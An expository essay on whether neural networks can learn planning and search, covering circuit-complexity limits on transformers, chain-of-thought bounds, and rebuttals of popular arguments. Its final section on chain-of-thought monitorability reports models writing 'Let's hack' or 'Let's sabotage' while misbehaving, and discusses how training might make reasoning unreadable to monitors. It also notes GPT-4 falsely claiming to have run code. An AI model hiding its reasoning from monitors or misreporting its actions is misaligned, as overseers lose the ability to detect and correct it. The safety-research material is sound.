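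One of these problems had an optimal policy of 765 pieces. DQN, a standard method that trains a network to estimate the Q-function, failed to come close to it even with 16,384 hidden units and a million training runs through the problem. With three steps of lookahead added, the agent earned nearly the optimal reward. Dong and colleagues attribute DQN's failure to the network's limited expressivity, but their own count of pieces casts doubt on this. One hidden layer of 16,384 units can produce up to 16,385 pieces. That is too few for the exact Q-function, which has about 40,000, but far more than the network needs to choose the right action everywhere. The network could therefore have represented a good enough policy, but training didn't find one.

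Dong and colleagues also tested more realistic tasks, including several with simulated robots, and found none where a sufficiently large network was unable to represent a Q-function good enough for the best known performance. Lookahead sped up learning in those tasks but did not improve performance further once the network had seen enough data. They also point out that the dynamics can be more complicated than the Q-function. A robot that sorts parcels does not need to predict the weather outside the window, even if its camera can see it.

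Later work confirms that problems with simple dynamics can have complicated solutions, but it also shows that the optimal policy may be simple. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a broad class of problems whose dynamics and rewards can be computed by small logic circuits of constant depth, but whose optimal Q-function needs circuits of exponential size at any constant depth. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) considers the policy separately from the Q-function. In one of its classes of problems, the dynamics are simple but finding the optimal action is NP-complete. In another, the dynamics and the optimal policy are both simple, and only the Q-function is hard to compute. A small network can choose the best action in this second class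 without computing how much reward will follow, so limited size does not favour planning there.

### Backward search in network layers

The view would have stronger support if a reasonably small network could carry out a search. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) constructs such networks for problems made up of objects and relations. A relational network, such as a graph network or a transformer, applies the same weights to every object or group of objects, so one set of weights can handle problems of different sizes.

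The search runs backwards from the goal. In Blocks World, a hand moves blocks one at a time and can only lift a block that has nothing on it. Suppose block A is on block B and the goal is to clear B. The last action must be to lift A off B, which requires A to have nothing on it and the hand to be empty. These conditions become the new subgoals, and the search repeats the step until it reaches conditions that already hold. In the network, each layer takes the search one step further back and works on all the subgoals at once. The network's depth therefore grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

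The network also has to track which conditions must hold together. Its breadth is the largest number of objects it handles as a group. If five conditions, each about two objects, can occur together, the network needs values for every group of ten objects. With 50 objects, there are about 10¹⁷ such groups, counting order and repeats.

Mao and colleagues reduce the breadth by achieving the conditions one after another. Their regression width, k, is the largest number of conditions that the search must protect while it works on the next. In Blocks World k is 1, because the agent must empty its hand without returning the block to the top of A. In Logistics, where vehicles carry packages between places, k is 0. If each condition involves at most β objects, a breadth of (k + 1)β is enough. For Blocks World this is four, which gives 6.25 million groups for 50 objects.

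The analysis sorts problems into three classes according to how the constructed network grows with the number of objects, for goals that consist of a single condition:

| Breadth | Depth | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Gripper, Assembly3 |
| Constant | Grows | Blocks World, Logistics, Rover, Elevator |
| Grows | Grows | Sokoban |

In Gripper, a robot moves directly between any two rooms, so it never has to find a path. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. When several boxes block the way, no simple rule determines the order in which to move them.

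Mao and colleagues tested the predictions about depth by using reinforcement learning to train networks on problems with about ten objects, then evaluating them on problems with more objects. One task, Assembly3, involves choosing three matching objects of different types. For the other two tasks, they trained one network with three layers and another whose number of layers increased with the number of objects, n.

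| Task and measure | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3, success rate | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3, success rate | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics, success rate | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, success rate | n/5 + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks World, average moves | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Blocks World, average moves | n/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

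These results support the theory. The networks with enough layers generalised to problems five times larger, while those with too few failed or used many more moves. The results also show that training can find good policies of about the predicted size. But Mao and colleagues did not examine what the trained networks compute. In Logistics, any method that passes information along the roads one link at a time needs more layers for longer routes, whether or not it resembles backward search.

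Blocks World also illustrates how little planning a task may require. Both networks cleared the target block every time, because putting loose blocks on the table at random eventually succeeds. A network needs to identify which blocks are in the way only if training rewards short solutions.

The theorems give upper bounds. A network of the stated size is large enough, but a smaller one might be too. Mao and colleagues describe some smaller networks that do less search. For some problems, a simple rule picks the right action and the right order of subgoals, so the network can follow a single chain back from the goal without exploring alternatives. If the network can also detect which blocks are above which, one further rule finds the top block in the stack immediately, and the network's depth no longer has to grow. Similarly, in mazes without loops, always turning right visits the passages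 in a fixed order. Strong pressure for small networks might therefore favour these rules over the general search.

Sokoban is a better candidate for a task that requires search. Mao and colleagues conclude that a network of fixed size probably cannot solve it in general. Their constructions alone cannot establish this, but Sokoban had already been proved PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE-complete problems probably have no efficient general solution by any method. The conclusion applies to solving puzzles of every size, but networks trained on small puzzles can solve many of them.

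### Whether training favours compactness

The argument from compactness also depends on training favouring compact solutions. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why it might. Designers may penalise large weights or make different parts of a network share weights, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. The size of the network also limits how much it can store. This limit matters little when a network has more weights than training examples, as many do, because it can then store an answer for every example. It matters much more when training keeps producing new situations, as in chess.

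Even a direct reward for compactness may not be enough. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective for transformers that counts the bits needed to describe the weights and to correct the network's remaining errors. They used it to train networks on parity, then tested them on strings longer than those in training. For comparison, they wrote a compact solution into the weights by hand.

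| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Rewards short descriptions | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Written by hand | Rewards short descriptions | 870 | 100% |

All three networks made no errors on the training examples. The handwritten solution, whose description was about 3,000 times shorter, scored much better on the objective, but training from random weights did not produce anything close to it. Shaw and colleagues found a similar failure in a much simpler network that only had to copy its input, so the special difficulty of parity does not fully explain the result.

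Hubinger and colleagues anticipated a problem of this kind. Gradient descent moves by small steps, so it can reach a search procedure only through a series of networks that each perform at least about as well as the last. A partly built search procedure may be useless, whereas a table or a set of rough rules improves with every entry or rule added. This makes the table or rules easier to reach, even if the finished version is much larger.

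### Short descriptions and long computations

A procedure with a short description can still need a large network to run it. "Try every plan and take the best" is short, but in a single forward pass the network's layers have to do all the work. In the NP-complete problems that Feng and Zhong describe, a small planner can represent the dynamics, but trying every sequence of 50 yes-or-no choices means checking about 10¹⁵ of them. Unless P = NP, no network whose size grows polynomially with the size of the problem can choose the optimal action in every case, whether it plans or not.

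Sharing weights between layers keeps a network's description short. In the search network for 5×5 mazes, for example, one copy of the weights describes all the repetitions. In most transformers each layer has its own weights, so training would have to find the same step repeatedly. Shaw and colleagues' bound on the description length grows in proportion to the number of steps the network can run, unless the layers share weights, in which case it doesn't grow with that number.

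Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on description length to favour search and a penalty on computing time to discourage it. Working out useful rules during training and storing them leaves the network less to compute when it runs. They also speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem ever contains a search. If they are right, the view holds for limits on description length but fails for limits on the number of units or layers. An ordinary network has limits of both kinds. The limit on layers matters less for a network that can save and reuse intermediate results, such as a recurrent network, because it can spread a long search over many passes.

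## The view that a network of fixed depth cannot plan

A transformer has the same number of layers however hard the question is, so in one forward pass it can build on earlier results only a fixed number of times. A search may need more steps as a maze grows or a plan gets longer. Some people conclude that transformers, and the language models built from them, cannot plan. The theorems behind this view are sound, but they concern a single forward pass on inputs that grow without limit, and popular versions of the argument often omit both conditions.

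The view is false if taken literally, because the search network for 5×5 mazes described earlier plans with a fixed depth of about 50 layers. It would fail on some larger mazes, where 24 rounds of search may not reach the goal. The claim worth examining is that no transformer of fixed depth can solve planning problems of every size in one pass.

### Why one forward pass falls within TC0

TC0 is the class of problems that logic circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding some constant inputs turns it into a gate that outputs 1 if at least k of n bits are 1. These gates make it easy to compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of ones. If Tₖ is 1 when the string has at least k ones and 0 otherwise, the sum T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − … is 1 for an odd number of ones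 and 0 for an even number.

Threshold circuits of constant depth can compute whatever a transformer layer computes, provided that each number has on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of tokens. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits. At each position, attention multiplies numbers to score the other positions, turns the scores into weights with exponentials and a division, and adds up as many as n weighted values. The circuits can multiply, divide and add up n such numbers, and copies of the circuit can work on all positions at once. If one layer takes depth c, then L layers take depth cL, which does not depend on n. The limit on precision matters because a circuit of polynomial size cannot handle numbers of unlimited length.

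How the hardware rounds also matters. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier proofs assume exact addition with one rounding at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after each addition. With rounding at every step and a constant number of bits, the paper proves that a transformer of fixed depth falls within AC0, the smaller class without majority gates. For example, the 16-bit format used by Llama 2 has no number between 256 and 258, so a running total that rises by one at a time gets stuck at 256. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity on long strings, so these transformers can't either. For numbers with log n bits, the paper proves the TC0 limit when the decimal point is fixed, but leaves it open for some floating-point formats.

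### Cups, graphs and unproved conjectures

The classes that matter here form a chain, in which each contains the one before:

| Class | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth without counting gates | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | Circuits of constant depth with counting gates | Parity, multiplication |
| NC1 | Circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates | Tracking five shuffled cups |
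| NL | Logarithmic memory, with lucky guesses allowed | Finding whether a directed graph has a path |
| P | Polynomial time | Evaluating a logic circuit |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory | Sokoban |

The cup problem is a standard test of state tracking, which means following how a situation changes. Someone shuffles five cups n times, and the task is to decide whether they end up in their original order. Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is NC1-complete, so a constant-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a question about cups. If a transformer of fixed depth could solve the cup problem for every n, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved this, or even that TC0 differs from P.

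An agent that predicts where a list of actions leads faces the same kind of problem, and its difficulty depends on the actions. If they are steps left and right along an open line, the agent only has to count them, so TC0 is enough. Shuffles are harder because their order matters.

Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one vertex of a graph to another, which a maze solver must also decide. The problem is NL-complete for directed graphs. NL contains NC1, so if the same conjecture holds, transformers of fixed depth cannot solve connectivity.

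### The hardness of general planning

General planning is much harder than finding a path through a given graph. In the usual formal description, a situation is a list of facts that are true or false, and each action requires some facts and changes others. A short description can therefore define a very large graph. For example, 20 facts can serve as the digits of a binary number, with actions that each add one when the digits meet that action's requirements. Getting from all zeros to all ones then takes 1,048,575 actions. Deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete in general.

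A program with only logarithmic memory can compute the output of any transformer that has fixed depth and one set of weights for all inputs. The space-hierarchy theorem proves that logarithmic memory is not enough to solve every problem in PSPACE. So no such transformer can solve every planning problem in one pass, and this result does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

But this result gives no reason to single out transformers. As with Sokoban, there is probably no efficient general method of any kind, yet people and computer programs can plan because the problems they face are small or have a helpful structure. Failing to solve PSPACE-complete problems therefore doesn't show that a system can't plan. The results about graphs and cups are more informative, because a laptop easily handles both problems at sizes where, if the conjectures hold, a given transformer must fail.

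### Adding layers

Depth does not have to grow much to solve these easier problems. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Such a network can combine steps in pairs. Given eight shuffles of the cups, it works out the joint effect of each consecutive pair, which leaves four shuffles. Repeating this leaves two, then one, so the network needs three rounds instead of eight.

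Merrill and Sabharwal prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n shuffles, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. So 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. The same formula holds for any regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise.

For graphs, each round doubles the length of the paths that the network can detect. Vertex j is within 2m steps of vertex i if some vertex k is within m steps of i and j is within m steps of k. A 5×5 maze takes five rounds, compared with 24 in the earlier network. For n vertices the construction needs 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices. 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion, which Merrill and Sabharwal describe as practically unbounded.

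The limit on graph size is tighter than it appears, because the network also needs n³ blank tokens as workspace, one for each combination of i, k and j. A graph with 128 vertices needs about 2.1 million blank tokens, and one with 2.1 billion vertices would need about 10²⁸. With a window of a million tokens, the construction can handle at most 99 vertices, for which 32 layers are already enough. Some of its attention heads also attend to later tokens, which an ordinary language model's heads cannot do.

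Training can find networks that use the extra depth. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a version of the cup problem, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. For each depth, they recorded the longest sequence that the best run could follow with at least 95 per cent accuracy. Following n shuffles took close to 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 layers, so doubling the length took about five more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network let it follow only about seven more shuffles. Expressivity and learnability agreed unusually well on this task, but the results come from the best runs, so they don't show what training usually finds.

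Even logarithmic depth is not enough to evaluate arbitrary logic circuits, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution. Evaluating these circuits can require a long series of steps that no known method shortens.

### Writing out the steps

A language model can also take more steps in a row by generating a chain of thought, the intermediate text that it writes and then reads before answering. Each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant depth can evaluate any logic circuit with T gates if it writes about T tokens. The position encodings describe the circuit. At each step, attention fetches the values of the next gate's two inputs, the feed-forward layer computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a token that later steps can read.

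With text of polynomial length, transformers can therefore solve every problem in P, including maze search. This construction uses a different transformer for each input length, because the position codes must describe a different circuit. A single transformer that runs a general program can handle every input length, as in the Turing machine constructions.

A transformer of fixed depth that writes only about log n tokens on an input of length n can still solve only problems in TC0, or in AC0 if its precision is constant. There are only polynomially many texts of that length, so a circuit of constant depth can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the model would have written.

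Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on permutations of five elements, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. A chain of thought greatly improved accuracy at low depth. Part of the benefit might have come from the extra information in the training examples, so they trained other models to predict the intermediate results without reading them back. Those models did consistently worse on these serial tasks than the models with a chain of thought, as the theory predicts if the benefit comes from reusing the results.

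A model can also feed its internal activations back into its layers without writing words. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that the number of these loops a network needs to evaluate a circuit grows with the circuit's depth, whereas their construction for written text uses tokens in proportion to the circuit's size. A circuit with a million gates arranged in 20 levels would take on the order of 20 loops or a million tokens. The looped network has to be large enough to process a whole level at once. Written text has a different advantage, which is that choosing tokens at random lets a model estimate the number of solutions to some problems when counting them exactly is too hard.

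### The minimum length of the text

Recent theorems also show that some problems need a long chain of thought. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. It proves that the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for parity, multiplication, finding a median and graph reachability.

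The proof for parity fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Each token of the text can then depend on only a limited number of the remaining bits. If the text is much shorter than the input, some bits affect neither the text nor the answer. Flipping one of these bits changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on some strings. Filling the text with dots instead of intermediate results does not help unless the number of dots grows faster than any power of the input length.

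Amiri and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 500 bits. The models learned parity when they wrote the running parity after each bit, or only every second or third value, but failed with longer gaps.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) obtains similar bounds from a different simplification. It assumes that, wherever the input is cut, only a fixed number of bits summarising the earlier part and a fixed number of individual tokens can affect what comes after. Under this assumption, it proves that the text must grow at least linearly for three tasks: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers that sum to zero with a given third in modular arithmetic, and graph reachability.

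The two models give different results for parity. In the model of Tomlinson and colleagues, computing parity needs no intermediate text, because a single bit can summarise the parity of everything before the cut. Which bound is relevant to a trained transformer therefore depends on which simplification describes it better. Neither bound follows from the TC0 limit, since parity and majority are both in TC0. Both bounds also concern the worst case, so many inputs may need less text.

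A linear bound does not rule out planning. A graph with 300 edges may take a few hundred tokens to search, which is an ordinary length for a model's reasoning. Tomlinson and colleagues construct a search procedure whose token count grows at most with the square of the number of vertices.

### Counting operations on LessWrong

The theorems above limit how many steps can follow one another, but some popular arguments count total operations instead. The LessWrong post *LLMs and computation complexity* starts from the true premise that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the token is to predict. The post gives the example of applying SHA-1, a cryptographic hash function, 500 times to a short string. It argues that a language model cannot give the result as its next token, because otherwise the model could solve every problem in constant time.

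That doesn't follow, because the example has a fixed size and so takes a fixed amount of computation. A commenter replied that a big enough network could contain a circuit for all 500 applications of SHA-1. Present designs still have too few layers for the task, unless the model has memorised the answer or found a shortcut. SHA-1 consists of 80 rounds that each depend on the one before, so 500 applications take 40,000 rounds in a row, and large language models have on the order of a hundred layers.

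The author then estimates that a model does about n² work to produce n tokens, so that without showing its working it cannot solve anything that takes more than n² steps. Tests on GPT-4 seemed to agree:

| Task | Steps, according to the author | Answer only | With working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 100 numbers | n log n | Right | Not tested |
| Square a 3×3 matrix | n³ | Wrong | Right |
| Find four numbers in a list with a given sum | n⁴ | Wrong | Right |

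The number of operations cannot explain these failures. Squaring a 3×3 matrix takes 27 multiplications, and the list of 50 numbers contains 230,300 sets of four, whereas one forward pass of even a fairly small language model performs billions of operations. Trying every set of four takes roughly n⁴ steps, but a faster method, which stores the sums of all 1,225 pairs and looks for two that add up to the target, takes only roughly n².

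GPT-4's correct answer in the four-number test turned out to be evidence against the argument. The response contained a program, a claim to have run it, and the numbers 64, 91, 39 and 47. When a commenter pointed out that ChatGPT could not run code, the author ran the program and got 64, 6, 96 and 75. Both sets add up to 241, so GPT-4 had produced a correct answer without the search that the author thought necessary. The author acknowledged that this may have been luck. With 50 numbers between 1 and 100, probably more than a thousand sets of four add up to 241.

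The author accepted the main objection, writing that "a large enough LLM could do any of these for small n", and compared this to multiplying small numbers in one's head but needing paper for larger ones. The author still doubted that training would find a circuit for SHA-1, because a nearly correct circuit gives a completely wrong output, which leaves gradient descent with no signal for improving it. This argument is about learnability, and it is better than the original. Another commenter preserved part of the original argument by restating it for finite sizes: for a given kind of problem, there is some size beyond which no practical model can solve it.

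The post also predicts that a language model could not beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, because the model cannot search the tree of possible games deeply enough. Against the best human, the post gives a model no chance if it writes only its moves, and calls a win unlikely but plausible if it can think out loud. The complexity argument doesn't support these predictions, because it concerns how difficulty grows with problem size and chess has a fixed board. Stockfish doesn't search the whole tree either. The post's other reason, that Stockfish uses each operation much more efficiently for chess, is more relevant. But it doesn't establish how much computation a model would need to beat a human, who examines far fewer positions than Stockfish.

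The author made an exception for programming, since a model that writes code can hand the computation to a machine without these limits.

### A theorem about hallucination

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) base a theorem on a similar count. They take a language model's computation to require about N²d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of the vectors that represent them. According to their Theorem 1, if the prompt contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n < N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They add that these agents cannot reliably check one another's answers to such tasks.

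The paper became widely known when Wired covered it in January 2026. Landymore's Futurism article about that coverage, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, quotes Vishal Sikka as saying of agents, "There is no way they can be reliable". The headline is broader than the theorem, which concerns only tasks above a certain complexity. The theorem also does not hold even under its own assumptions.

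The argument's most basic mistake is to compare the computation for one token with the computation for a whole task. N²d is meant to measure the computation needed to read the prompt and choose the next token, but an answer can contain thousands of tokens, each with its own forward pass. Sikka and Sikka give the example of listing every string of k tokens from a set of n. For k = 10 and n = 2 there are 1,024 strings, and a model that lists them writes at least 10,240 tokens, so its computation grows with the list. They also claim that the model cannot work out how many strings there are, but the number is nᵏ, which takes a few multiplications to compute.

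They also treat the number of steps one algorithm takes as the number the problem requires. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n³ steps, but Strassen's method from 1969 takes about n^2.81, and later methods take fewer. Even n³ would not exceed their bound. Two n×n matrices fill at least 2n² tokens, so if N is the number of tokens, N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, N² is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method needs one million multiplications.

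Sikka and Sikka's example of checking an answer has the same flaw. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they would compare it with all the others, about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. They reach this number by ruling out bounds, heuristics and other shortcuts in advance. A textbook method that builds up the best routes through smaller sets of cities finds the exact answer in about 420 million steps. By their own measurement, a small version of Llama performs 260 times that many operations on a 17-token prompt.

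The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, which shows that a sufficiently larger time limit makes some additional yes-or-no problems solvable. The theorem does not show that matrix multiplication or route planning is among them. That would require a lower bound, which is a proof that every possible algorithm for the task is slow, and an upper bound such as O(n³) is not a substitute. Tomlinson and colleagues note that such proofs are virtually nonexistent for specific problems beyond linear time.

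Even where a lower bound exists, it means only that a limited machine fails on some inputs, not on all of them. Sikka and Sikka also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task properly, so no number of correct answers could count against the theorem.

Tomlinson and colleagues give a sound version of the argument. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least t(n) steps, and one forward pass takes on the order of n² steps, then the chain of thought must have at least about t(n)/n² tokens. Otherwise, running the transformer would be a faster algorithm. A problem that needs n⁵ steps would thus require about n³ tokens. NP-hard problems also have no chain of thought of polynomial length unless P = NP. The time-hierarchy theorem therefore implies that some tasks need long chains of thought, without implying that models must fail at them.

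### Ten thousand reasoning tokens

Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations for a 17-token prompt on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights. That is 6.4 billion operations per token, or about two for each weight. Their formula, N²d, gives only about 890,000 for N = 17 tokens and vectors of d = 3,072 numbers. It therefore leaves out more than 99.999 per cent of the work, most of which comes from multiplying by the weights.

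If the same model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about 64 trillion operations, 588 times as many as it uses to process the prompt. Attention to the growing text adds somewhat more. An n³ algorithm with n = 40,000 takes the same number of steps. The model may still be unable to run such an algorithm, because most of its operations multiply activations by fixed weights and only a few may contribute to the task. But the computation used to process the prompt doesn't limit how much the model can do before it answers.

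Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models and say that "intuitively" they don't believe such models overcome the limits. One reason is that each reasoning token still comes from the same basic operation, and a single step of the task may need more computation than that operation can do. Li and colleagues' construction avoids this problem by breaking any circuit into steps that a small transformer can perform. Sikka and Sikka's other reason is that models have far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This is true of tasks that need exponentially many steps, such as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. But anyone writing out all the moves faces the same problem, and a program of a few lines can print them.

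They also concede that several models working together can do more than one model can. Vishal Sikka made a broader concession to Wired, quoted by Landymore: "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The theorem explicitly covers agents, but most agents are systems of this kind, so the concession largely undercuts it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Work by agents in 2026 also contradicts the broad conclusion. In September, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result for which Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the computer-checkable version, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the main run took place between 7 and 17 August. The agents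 generated about six billion tokens and wrote 13 million lines in the programming language Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems used in the proof.

The agents were rewriting a known argument, so the project doesn't show that they could have discovered it. But the work required many thousands of steps that depended on one another, and a single mistake would have made Lean reject the proof. Agents incapable of functional work could not have finished it.

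The project also shows how a system can go beyond what its model does in one pass. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build the platform, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents used its record of which theorems depended on which to decide what to prove next, so they did not have to keep the plan in their activations, or even in one model's text. They also didn't need to trust one another's proofs, because Lean checked them.

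This success is consistent with a complexity theorem about growing inputs, because the agents solved one very large problem, not every problem in a class. But it counts against using such a theorem to predict that agents will fail at a particular large task. That prediction would require estimates of how many steps the task takes and how many the whole system can perform.

### Limits on a single pass

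The narrower claim about one forward pass fits the behaviour of recent models. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on their three tasks at sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 questions at each size. With reasoning turned off and no working in the answer, accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning turned on, accuracy was nearly perfect at every size, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input size.

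They also turned off the internal reasoning and told the model to write a fixed number of words before answering. For graph reachability and the number-matching task, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the accuracy lost on large inputs, while 200 words gave nearly perfect answers at size 101. Results were worse on the third task, deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total, so a model may not take small steps even when it could solve the problem that way.

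The TC0 limit cannot fully explain these failures, because a single majority gate solves the third task. A trained model can be much more limited in one pass than the theorem requires. Researchers have to measure how far a particular model can plan without writing anything down.

When a problem needs enough steps in a row, a transformer of fixed depth has to spread the work over several passes and carry the intermediate results from one to the next. In an ordinary language model, those results go largely into text that people can read, so some researchers see the depth limit as an opportunity for oversight.

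## The view that limited depth forces long plans into readable text

Some researchers reason that if a dangerous plan takes more steps than fit in one forward pass, some of the reasoning should appear in the chain of thought, where people or other programs can read it before the model acts. The limit on steps is well established, but the conclusion also depends on whether the text means what it appears to mean and on how much reasoning dangerous plans require.

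### From late layers back to early ones

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases the argument on how information moves through a transformer. Information moves up from one layer to the next, and attention carries it from earlier positions in the text to later ones. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token, which the model writes and then reads back in at the first layer. Suppose a model has 26 layers and a calculation takes 100 steps, each of which needs a layer and depends on the step before. The model then needs at least four passes, and it has to use tokens to carry results between them at least three times.

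Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this text by default. They call this the externalised reasoning property. The need for working memory follows from the transformer's design, but the claim that people can understand the text is empirical. Models first learn to write by predicting human text, so they tend to use words as people do. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could change if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, because such training does not reward legible reasoning.

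They also distinguish between needing to think out loud and tending to do so. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved, which helps a monitor, a program that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious behaviour. But it is unclear how often the models needed to write these phrases and how often they did so out of habit. The depth argument applies only where the writing was necessary. Further training could remove a habit without changing the model's depth.

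### Counting the steps between readable points

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of how much a model can do between one token and the next, because an attention layer does more than a layer of simple units and there is no agreed definition of a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count gates in a circuit instead. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a function such as max(0, z) to one number. All numbers have the same fixed precision. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network f is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

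Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P).

The number of gates in C must grow at most polynomially with the number of weights in the network. Without this condition, a huge lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for almost any function.

The definition also requires a choice of which points in the computation people can read. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. Each readable point is a function of the readable points that feed into it, and opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any of these functions. If a model reasons in readable tokens, its opaque serial depth equals the depth of one forward pass on the longest text it can handle, no matter how many tokens it writes.

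Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies max(0, z), so the layer is two gates deep. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights, adds the results and applies max(0, z). The multiplications run in parallel, so together they add one gate of depth. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two more gates and max(0, z) takes one, which makes the layer four gates deep. The output needs one gate for multiplication and two for addition. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

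Adding in pairs also keeps transformers shallow. For a text of T tokens with D activations at each position, the longest sums in a layer have T or D terms and take about log₂ T or log₂ D rounds. A transformer with L layers therefore has opaque serial depth O(L(log T + log D)), where O means "up to a constant factor". A recurrent network passes a state from each token to the next, so a path can run along the whole text as well as up through the layers. The path takes at most L steps up and T steps along, each about log D deep, so the network's opaque serial depth is O((L + T) log D).

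With 26 layers, 1,152 activations and 32,768 tokens, log₂ D is 11 when rounded up and log₂ T is 15. Ignoring constants, the transformer's depth is 26 × (15 + 11) = 676, while the recurrent network's is (26 + 32,768) × 11, or about 361,000. Doubling the number of tokens adds 26 to the transformer's depth but nearly doubles the recurrent network's.

Some recurrent designs are much shallower than this formula suggests. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mamba, which usually processes one token after another but can be computed in parallel, with the same outputs and only a logarithmic increase in depth. The shallowest circuit determines the depth, so Mamba's depth is measured on the parallel version.

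Other design changes can add far more depth. A model that feeds its activations back into its first layer, instead of writing tokens, multiplies its opaque serial depth by the number of times it does this, assuming nobody can read the activations. If the model can also store unreadable activations and return to them in later conversations, no bound in terms of L, T and D applies.

### Measurements of the Gemma models

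Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, with tokens as the readable points.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each is at most 169 gates deep. The other four attend to the whole text and are each at most 151 + 2 log₂ T gates deep. Reading in a token and scoring the candidates for the next one add 48. The total depth is at most 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, which comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. Doubling the length would add only eight gates to this bound.

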